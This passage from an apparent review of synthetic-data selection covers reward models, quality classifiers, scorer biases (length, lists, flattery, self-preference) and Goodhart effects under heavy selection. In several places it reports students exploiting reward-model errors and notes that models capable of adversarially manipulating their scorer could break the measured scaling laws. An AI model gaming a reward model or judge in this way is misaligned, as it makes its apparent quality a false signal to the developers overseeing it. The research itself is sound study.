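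Four of the five smaller students scored higher when trained on answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on those from the 405-billion-parameter version, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The fifth scored 0.7 points lower. These differences are too small to show that the smaller Llama is the better teacher, because drawing a different random sample of prompts could change a student's result by as much as 0.9 points. It is safer to conclude that the larger Llama, which costs far more to run, gave no reliable advantage.

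The researchers explain the paradox by compatibility, comparing a small student to a primary-school pupil with a university textbook. In support of this, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model learned best from its own instruction-tuned version, ahead of every larger generator. To predict a generator's value before any fine-tuning, they propose a compatibility-adjusted reward:

CAR(𝒟, θ) = r(𝒟) / (1 + β·L(𝒟, θ))

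Here r(𝒟) is the average reward of the answers, L(𝒟, θ) is the student's loss on them before fine-tuning, and β sets how much the loss counts. The researchers used β = 3. Suppose one generator's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The first generator scores 10/4 = 2.50 and the second scores 9/3.4 = 2.65. The second scores higher because its answers are more familiar to the student, despite their slightly lower average reward.

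This adjustment improved the predictions very little. Averaged over the five students, the rank correlation with the students' results was 0.871 for the average reward from the best of three reward models and 0.889 for CAR. Under the same approximation as for the pretraining scores, that raises the chance of picking the better of two generators from about 84% to 85%. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since the weakest of the three had a correlation of only 0.566.

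The formula also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale, which training does not fix. If we subtract 5 from both rewards in the example, the scores become 1.25 and 1.18, and the order reverses. A developer who wants to penalise unfamiliar answers would first need to fix the scale of the rewards.

A correlation of 0.871 is far higher than either classifier achieved with rephrased web text, but it may not show that preference scores predict training value, because GPT judges supplied the result being predicted. In another comparison, a student trained on GPT-4's answers averaged 5.72, against 16.15 for one trained on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its answers were shorter and the judges preferred longer ones. If so, the experiment measures the judges' preference for length as well as the student's ability.

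Mathematics is a cleaner test because answers are right or wrong. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics with answers from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A Llama model trained on the specialist's answers averaged 57.33 over seven tests, and one trained on GPT-4o-mini's averaged 57.36. When the student was a Qwen model, the specialist's answers were slightly better, with 63.42 against 63.08, and a combination of both was best at 64.19. So judges' preferences don't fully explain the weak link between a generator's strength and the performance of models trained on its answers.

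### What filtering adds to random selection

Xu and colleagues eliminated differences between generators by having one model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, write five answers to each prompt. They scored the answers with a reward model called ArmoRM, then fine-tuned student models on the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring answer, or a single sampled answer, which served as the random baseline.

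| Answer used for training | 4B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring of five | 13.92 | 17.42 |
| One sampled answer | 13.76 | 16.77 |
| Lowest-scoring of five | 12.01 | 15.14 |

Choosing the best answer gained less than 0.7 points over sampling, and for the 4-billion-parameter student the gain is well within the variation between samples of prompts. Choosing the worst answer lost more than 1.6 points with both students. Either the reward model identifies bad answers more reliably than it ranks good ones, or bad answers harm a student more than excellent ones help it. In either case, a developer would get most of the benefit by discarding the worst answers, and would gain little from generating five candidates per prompt to keep only the best.

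Filtering for correctness shows a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues had about 2.3 million maths problems with answers from the specialist Qwen model. They asked GPT-4o-mini to solve each problem twice, and treated Qwen's answer as reliable if both attempts reached the same final answer as Qwen. About 800,000 examples passed. The next table compares training sets for a student model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

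| Training set | Examples | Average over seven maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Checked examples plus a broader selection of problems | 1.6 million | 64.19 |
| All examples | 2.3 million | 63.59 |
| Checked examples only | 0.8 million | 63.55 |
| The 1.6 million plus 500,000 low-quality examples | 2.1 million | 62.95 |

The checked examples alone trained the student as well as a dataset nearly three times as large. But the comparison didn't include a random subset of 800,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed. Any third of the data might have worked as well if the student gains little from additional examples. Chen and colleagues had included a random subset in their comparison, which is needed to tell these explanations apart.

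The broader mixture did better than the checked examples, even though many of its answers had not passed the check. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its wider range of questions. The check probably narrows that range by removing more of the hard problems, since a problem passes only if GPT-4o-mini can solve it. With a 72-billion-parameter student model, the mixture again beat the full dataset, by 71.84 to 70.96.

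The last row is the clearest case here of filtering that improved the student rather than just shortening its training. The low-quality examples included very long problems and problems made harder with added constraints, which sometimes made them unsolvable. Adding half a million of these examples lowered the score by 1.2 points. Removing all the synthetic problems was worse, lowering the average to 62.53, so the best policy was to keep most of the synthetic data and drop a recognisably bad part.

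### When the cleanest labels don't train the best classifier

The most direct comparison of data scores and training results comes from a small experiment with African languages. In *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) studied two tasks, sorting news by topic and recognising sentiment, in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each task in each language, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote labelled examples, and a 32-billion-parameter version judged them. Five selection methods each picked 64 examples from the same pool. The researchers added 64 real examples and trained a small classifier, XLM-RoBERTa base.

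They measured the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common categories equal weight. The table shows averages over the eight combinations.

| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Judged quality | Macro-F1 of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 examples, no selection | 0.767 | 0.662 | 0.167 |
| AlpaGasus rule: highest judged quality | 0.890 | 0.749 | 0.202 |
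| DEITA rule: quality, complexity and variety | 0.869 | 0.737 | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ: random choice after strict checks | 0.836 | 0.718 | 0.133 |
| CoSDA-V2: ranking after strict checks | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.163 |

CoSDA-V2, which the researchers designed, selected the examples with the most reliable labels, but student models trained on them did no better than those trained on unselected examples. The AlpaGasus rule produced the best student models, although its labels were only the second most reliable. The rank correlation between label correctness and macro-F1, calculated within each of the eight combinations, averaged 0.04 and was positive in four and negative in four. Ha Xuan and colleagues conclude that a clean dataset and a useful one are different things, and that developers should report both label correctness and student performance for the same selected examples.

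The results fit that conclusion but are too noisy to support much more. The AlpaGasus rule's lead over no selection has a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.093, so it could be zero. Its lead over CoSDA-V2 shrinks from 0.039 to about 0.011 without Amharic news, one of the eight combinations. In three of the eight, nearly all methods produced the same score because the classifier had failed to learn the task. When the researchers left these three out, the correlation between label correctness and macro-F1 across the five methods rose from 0.10 to 0.50. They used one random seed, one generator and one judge, and no speaker of the languages checked the text.

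One preference score, the AlpaGasus rule, did succeed. It ranks examples by judged quality, and it came first on both judged quality and macro-F1, although it led CoSDA-V2 on quality by only 0.003. Variety doesn't explain the result, since the examples it selected were the least varied of the five sets. One possible explanation is that CoSDA's strict checks removed examples the classifier needed. Amharic examples passed one of these checks least often, and CoSDA-V2 fell furthest below unselected data in that language. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation by adding the same checks to the AlpaGasus rule.

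### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Reward models also guide training directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the student writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make this training extremely slow.

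Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but it hardly tells the student which to prefer. The relevant quantity is the reward variance over the student's own answers:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent answers to the prompt x. If the variance is small, the objective is nearly flat and the student barely changes. The proof shows that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as Var^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

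To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter student with several reward models. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality, so they could measure the other models' accuracy exactly. Five were ordinary reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the student. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between scores.

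| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the student | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Three quarters from the student | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Half from the student | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| A quarter from the student | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the student | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
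| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The student's true quality improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. Accuracy still mattered, because with an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could eventually fall as the student exploited the reward model's errors. Variance and accuracy together predicted the improvement after one pass through the prompts better than either did alone.

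This problem doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because compressing the scores leaves the highest-scoring answer in first place. When the largest reward model built by Liu and colleagues picked one of eight answers to each test problem, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter maths model rose from 67.2 to 73.0. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Optimal here means that it finds the answer with the highest true reward, which isn't necessarily the answer that would teach another model the most.

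The last two columns of the table do matter for filtering. The reward model trained on none of the student's answers scored highest of the five ordinary ones on the public dataset, at 76.2%, but ranked only 58.7% of the student's own pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The same can happen when a developer picks a reward model from a public leaderboard and applies it to a new generator. The developer could catch this before filtering by measuring the reward model's accuracy on a sample of that generator's answers.

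## What do quality classifiers and reward models respond to besides quality?

Quality classifiers and reward models are trained on examples labelled better or worse, and they learn to rely on any feature that separates the two groups. Some of these features, such as a certain length, layout or confident tone, have little to do with how much a model can learn from a text. A generator can easily produce them in every document, so a scorer that rewards them can give a whole synthetic dataset high scores for reasons other than quality.

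### How likeness to a reference becomes distance from the web

For a classifier trained on reference text and web text, dividing the top and bottom of the ideal score p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) by p_web(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

The score rises with the ratio r(x), so the classifier ranks documents by that ratio. A document can have a high ratio because it is common in the reference pile or because it is rare on the web. Suppose plain explanatory articles make up 8 of every 1,000 documents in the reference pile and 8 of every 1,000 on the web, while worked exam answers make up 2 per 1,000 in the reference pile and 0.1 per 1,000 on the web. The articles have a ratio of 1 and score 0.5. The exam answers have a ratio of 20 and score 0.95, even though they are a quarter as common as the articles in the reference pile.

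*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* derives what this does to the filtered dataset. If the filter keeps web pages with a ratio of at least τ, the distribution of the kept text is

p_kept(x) = w(x)·p_ref(x), where w(x) = 1 / (Z·r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This filter gives zero weight to all reference text below the cutoff, whereas a filter that reproduced the reference pile would have w(x) = 1 everywhere. With τ = 5, the filter removes the plain articles in the example from the training data, even though the developer trusted them enough to put them in the reference pile.

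The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets and cutoffs. As filtering became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, generally improved, while loss on the reference text usually fell at first and then rose. With two reference sets, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. When the researchers used ARC-Easy itself as the reference, both measures improved together.

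They then split one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring tenth kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. Discarding the low-scoring part seems to have improved benchmark accuracy. Models trained on web text that a competing method selected to match the whole reference set predicted that set better, but had lower benchmark accuracy when the reference was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers.

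In another experiment, a student trained on the top 1% of text from a second round of filtering reached 53.8% accuracy, while one trained on that round's reference set reached 50.1%. The reference set was itself the top 20% of web text from a first round, so the result doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully collected text.

Synthetic text can differ from web text just because every document follows the same template. The ratio doesn't show whether text is rare on the web because it is good or because only a language model writes that way.

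The classifier can also pick up accidental differences between the two sets. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web documents, and the classifier trained on it gave higher scores to shorter text. Changing the lengths in the reference set did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers selected shorter web documents for the comparison set.

### A comparison with shuffled text

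To test whether classifier scores form a scale from clean to dirty, the researchers controlled the quality of web datasets by randomly shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of the documents. A dataset with 20% of its documents shuffled is cleaner than one with 60% shuffled.

Their criterion compares two students on the dirtier data. Dataset A counts as better than dataset B if

L(θ_A, B) ≤ L(θ_B, B)

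where L(θ_A, B) is the loss on B of a student trained on A for a given number of steps. This may seem impossible, since the second student trained on exactly the kind of text in the test. It can happen because training is imperfect, and a student may learn faster from cleaner examples.

The shuffled datasets mostly behaved this way. Students trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted dirtier mixtures better than students trained on those dirtier mixtures did. The student trained on completely unshuffled text was an exception, presumably because it had no shuffled tokens to learn from.

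Classifier scores produced no such order. When the researchers divided web text into bands by score, students trained on the middle bands did better at both ends of the scale. They predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than a student trained on those pages did. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

This is strong evidence against reading the score as a general measure of cleanliness, but weaker evidence against using it at all, because good data can fail the test. For example, training on excellent mathematics might do very little to help a model predict sports news. The researchers conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject.

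### What a Wikipedia style adds to the score

Classifiers trained on educational ratings have a related weakness. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rewrote 100,000 random web documents from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia. The model was told to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each document on the usual scale from 0 to 5.

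| Classifier | Original page | Wikipedia-style version | Low-scoring pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of pages scoring 2 or less that passed a cutoff of 3 after rewriting. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. These shares are modest, but pages scoring 2 or less are very common on the web, so a few percent of them could be a large part of what a filter lets through. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu, rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas.

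Some of the increase in score may be deserved, because rewriting a messy web page can remove menus and broken sentences. But no one checked how well the model had preserved the information, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train a student on the rewritten pages. The style itself seems to have limited value, since Niklaus and colleagues found that a student trained on their Wikipedia-style paraphrases did worse than one trained on ordinary filtered web text. Style can also lower the score of useful data, as when rephrasing lowered the educational scores of the tables and maths problems.

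Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifiers learn from. Master's students given the same instructions as the language model rated 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. This probably overstates the usual gap, because the sample came from documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting. A classifier that reproduced such ratings perfectly would be just as lenient.

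### How filtering concentrates leaked test questions

Benchmark questions on public websites can contaminate training data. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested whether quality filters make this contamination more likely.

In one experiment, 35 benchmark questions with their solutions were hidden among 99,965 web documents, and four classifiers scored everything. Of the questions, 25 came from MMLU and GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a harder science test. DCLM's classifier placed all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked such questions highly, though less consistently.

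The effect on the training data follows from a simple ratio:

share after filtering = share before × (fraction of leaked items kept) / (fraction of all documents kept)

If a filter keeps every leaked question but only 5% of the documents, the questions' share of the data rises by a factor of 1 / 0.05 = 20. In this test, the 25 questions would go from 0.025% of the 100,000 documents to 0.5% of the remaining 5,000. A filter that keeps 10% of the documents, as DCLM's did, can raise the share by a factor of at most 10. Filtering adds no copies of the questions, so the student trains on them more often only if the developer keeps the length of training the same while using the smaller pool.

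Godey and colleagues also found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo-2, which includes text filtered by DCLM, compared with 1% for OLMo-1. The increase fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two datasets differ in more than the filter and some matches are generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

The likely cause is that test questions with worked solutions resemble the classifier's reference text. For DCLM's classifier, that text consists of instructions and answers from the synthetic dataset OpenHermes 2.5 and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

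A filter can be useful without favouring test questions. Godey and colleagues trained a classifier on ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, and it did not noticeably rank benchmark items higher. In training runs of 50 billion tokens, the top 10% of web text chosen by this classifier was one of the two best of the four datasets tested, along with FineWeb-Edu. However, their final models trailed many others on benchmarks, and they name several possible causes besides the filter.

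### Length, lists and flattery in reward models

Long answers often contain more useful information than short ones, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't establish that a reward model is biased toward length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effects of length and other features by changing one at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten.

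People compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. Four reward models and three language models used as judges compared the same kinds of pairs. Across these models, the version with a list won 89.5% of the time and the longer version won 60.1% of the time. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons overall.

A strong preference isn't always an error, because people may share it. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The model judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

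The reward models' training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences, so a reward model can learn a strong preference from a slight pattern in its data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Over the five features, the average correlation with preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

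Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem alongside either a short correct answer or a long one. The short answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. An older model favoured the long correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above them. The newer models had trained on data selected to remove a preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected the bias.

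Fein and colleagues found a more consistent bias against expressions of uncertainty. When they added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring answers would therefore tend to remove honest expressions of uncertainty, leaving fewer examples for models trained on its output to learn from.

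### Familiar phrasing and a judge's own style

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so low perplexity means familiar phrasing. If judge models favour low-perplexity text, they will favour their own output, which usually has the lowest perplexity for them.

Familiarity appears to explain only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on answers in different languages and reports a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and perplexity, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the outputs most familiar to each judge, using a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. It was higher for programs that judges correctly recognised as their own.

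Hiding the names of the models does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. This suggests that judges respond to shared style or preferred kinds of evidence rather than to a name.

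*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no clear self-preference when models evaluated selections in a set-up that removed differences in writing style. The judges appeared to prefer their own selections, but this preference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. The result conflicts with familiarity as a general explanation for self-preference, but it is compatible with a bias that works through style. The same judges did change their scores when the researchers changed the label saying who made a selection.

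A student can also inherit the style that a judge favours. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three models answer the same 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned students on each set of answers, and then used the same three models as judges. They averaged a student's win rates under its own generator and one other judge, then calculated how far the rate under its own generator exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average. If the average is 50%, a score of 27.9% means that the student won about 64% of comparisons with its own generator as judge and 36% with the other.

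| Generators, which also acted as judges | Mistral 7B student | Qwen2.5 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour both students and the measure would detect no bias. A low score therefore means that two judges agree, possibly because they share a bias. Li and colleagues also found that the effect grew with the share of synthetic data and was largest for the smallest students, perhaps because these learn mainly the features that recur most often.

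### Why synthetic text is especially exposed

The generator and the scorer are often trained on data from the same sources. DCLM's reference data includes model-written instructions, so text from another instruction-tuned model already resembles that data and differs from ordinary web text. This probably helps explain why rephrasing raised the DCLM score in nearly every Hugging Face experiment, including those that produced weak student models. Language models also produced the ratings used to train the educational classifiers. In NVIDIA's translation pipeline, the same model wrote and judged the text.

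Scorer bias is a bigger problem when the data is repetitive. Thousands of people with different habits write web pages, so a classifier that favors numbered lists will still select a mixture of styles. But a single generator may use a numbered list in nearly every answer. The scorer then makes the same error on nearly the whole dataset, and averaging over more examples doesn't reduce it.

### How far debiasing succeeds

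One remedy is to add training examples in which the worse answer has the feature the model favours. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers from a preference dataset to make them, for example, longer or vaguer, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same.

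| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method worked well where the reward models had been far from human preferences. It made the match slightly worse for flattery and lists, because the original models had rated these features no higher than people did and the new examples overcorrected.

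Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal state. They averaged its activations (the numbers inside the network) for long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. Before the reward model computes its score, the method removes that direction from the activation h:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

This reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position with little effect on general accuracy. It did not work well on the biases toward flattery and particular models' styles, apparently because no single direction represents them. These failures are a problem for synthetic data, where the scorer's preference for a model's style may be the main concern.

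Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a length penalty during reinforcement learning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the loss. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change with the penalty, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

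The same researchers re-examined an earlier correction that adjusts rewards for length. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the correction left the four newest reward models favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

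Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias was removed or only moved, even if the true quality of every answer is known. A corrected reward model can help with one generator and do harm with another. They recommend using the corrected model to select outputs from at least two different generators, then checking the selected outputs for correctness, length, confidence and flattery.

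## Why does selecting harder on an imperfect score stop helping?

Every quality score contains some error, even after developers have corrected it for length or flattery. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people select on such a score: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law has a simple statistical core. Write the score as

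S = V + X

where V is an example's true value for training and X is the scorer's error. An example can reach the top of the ranking through high value or a lucky error, and most examples at the top have some of both. Their scores therefore overstate their value, and the overstatement grows as selection becomes stricter.

### Error that follows a normal distribution

Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If we measure scores and values in standard deviations from their averages, an example with score s has an expected value of

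E[V | S = s] = r·s

where r is the correlation between score and value. When a pipeline keeps the top fraction q of examples, their average score is φ(z)/q. Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and z is the cutoff with a fraction q above it. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, which gives an average score of 1.75. With a correlation of 0.6, the average value is 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05.

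| Share kept | Average score | Average value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 1.35 |

The difference and the value both grow with every row, so stricter selection keeps helping, but each tenfold increase in candidates adds less. Filling a dataset of a given size from the top 1% instead of the top 10% requires ten times as many candidates and raises the average value by 0.55. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% requires another tenfold increase and adds only 0.42.

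Errors of this kind can make a dataset disappointing, but they can't make it worse than a less selective one. A decline requires another cause, such as rare but enormous scoring errors or a relation between score and value that breaks down at high scores. Selection can also harm the dataset as a whole, for example by removing rare content, even while the average value of single examples rises.

### Rare but enormous errors

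Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse errors with a heavy tail, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if value and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as the cutoff t rises

In the limit of ever stricter selection, the selected examples are no better than a random sample. If the error's tail is very light and value has no upper bound, their average value instead rises without limit.

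With light tails, an example with a very high score most likely has both a fairly high value and a fairly large error. With a heavy-tailed error, the high score is more likely to come from a single huge error, so the example's value needn't be unusual.

An invented example shows the same pattern. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals the true value for 999 documents in 1,000. The remaining document has some feature, perhaps a particular page header, that adds ten points to its score regardless of its value. The top 10% of documents by score then have an average value of 1.74, and the top 1% average 2.43, but the top 0.1% average about 0 because almost all of them have the header. This score has a correlation of 0.95 with true value over the whole collection, yet at the strictest cutoff it does far worse than the score with a correlation of 0.6, whose selected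 documents average 2.02. A correlation measured on ordinary documents is therefore a poor guide to how well a score works when only the very highest-scoring documents are kept.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that looked approximately normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the ones they found scored only modestly higher and were extremely unlikely as model output.

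This is mildly reassuring, but the test measured the distribution of scores because nobody knew the errors. A sample of 16,000 texts also can't rule out an error that affects one document in a million. In a pipeline that filters billions of documents, that error would occur thousands of times. The proofs about selection also assume that error is independent of value, an assumption the researchers think is false in practice.

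### Measuring the decline

To measure how true quality changes under selection, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a smaller model's scores and scored the resulting answers with the large model.

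They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution of answers after optimisation, π, with the original distribution π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as answers that were once rare become common.

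For best-of-n, we can calculate it exactly. Let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Originally all ranks are equally likely. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

A filter that keeps the top fraction q of answers multiplies the probability of each kept answer by 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q). Keeping the top 1% gives a divergence of 4.6, about the same as best-of-270.

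With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(α − β·d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the entire gain has gone. The table gives the curve for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

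| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The peak is at about 1,400 candidates, but the curve around it is very flat. Generating 1,000 candidates instead of 100 costs ten times as much and gains 0.07. With constants like these, a developer using best-of-n would run out of money long before the selection did serious harm.

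Reinforcement learning can go further because each update starts from a model that earlier updates have changed. Its formula was R(d) = d(α − β·log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence, since reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence for the same improvement.

The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

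### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret the curve with a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors | A judge happens to overrate a mediocre answer |
| Extremal | The relation between score and value changes at the extremes | Longer answers are better up to a point, and then they are padded |
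| Causal | The score follows a feature that accompanies value but doesn't produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words adds no information |
| Adversarial | The optimised model manipulates the score | A generator learns how the scorer works and exploits it |

The normal distribution example is the regressional form. True reward would always rise in that case, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form. In this form, optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial behaviour from the models they used, and they warn that their formulas might fail for models capable of it.

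If the extremal form causes the decline, retraining the scorer on the answers it currently selects should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that under reinforcement learning, splitting the same distance into k stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β·d·log k to the true reward. They assume that α and β stay the same at every stage, and they did not test the prediction. Fresh reward models would not remove the regressional part of the loss.

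The experiment also doesn't measure how the large reward model's scores differ from what people want. The large and small models both came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that a comparison between them can't detect.

### How much selection a scorer can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the decline depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from selection is at most

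σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

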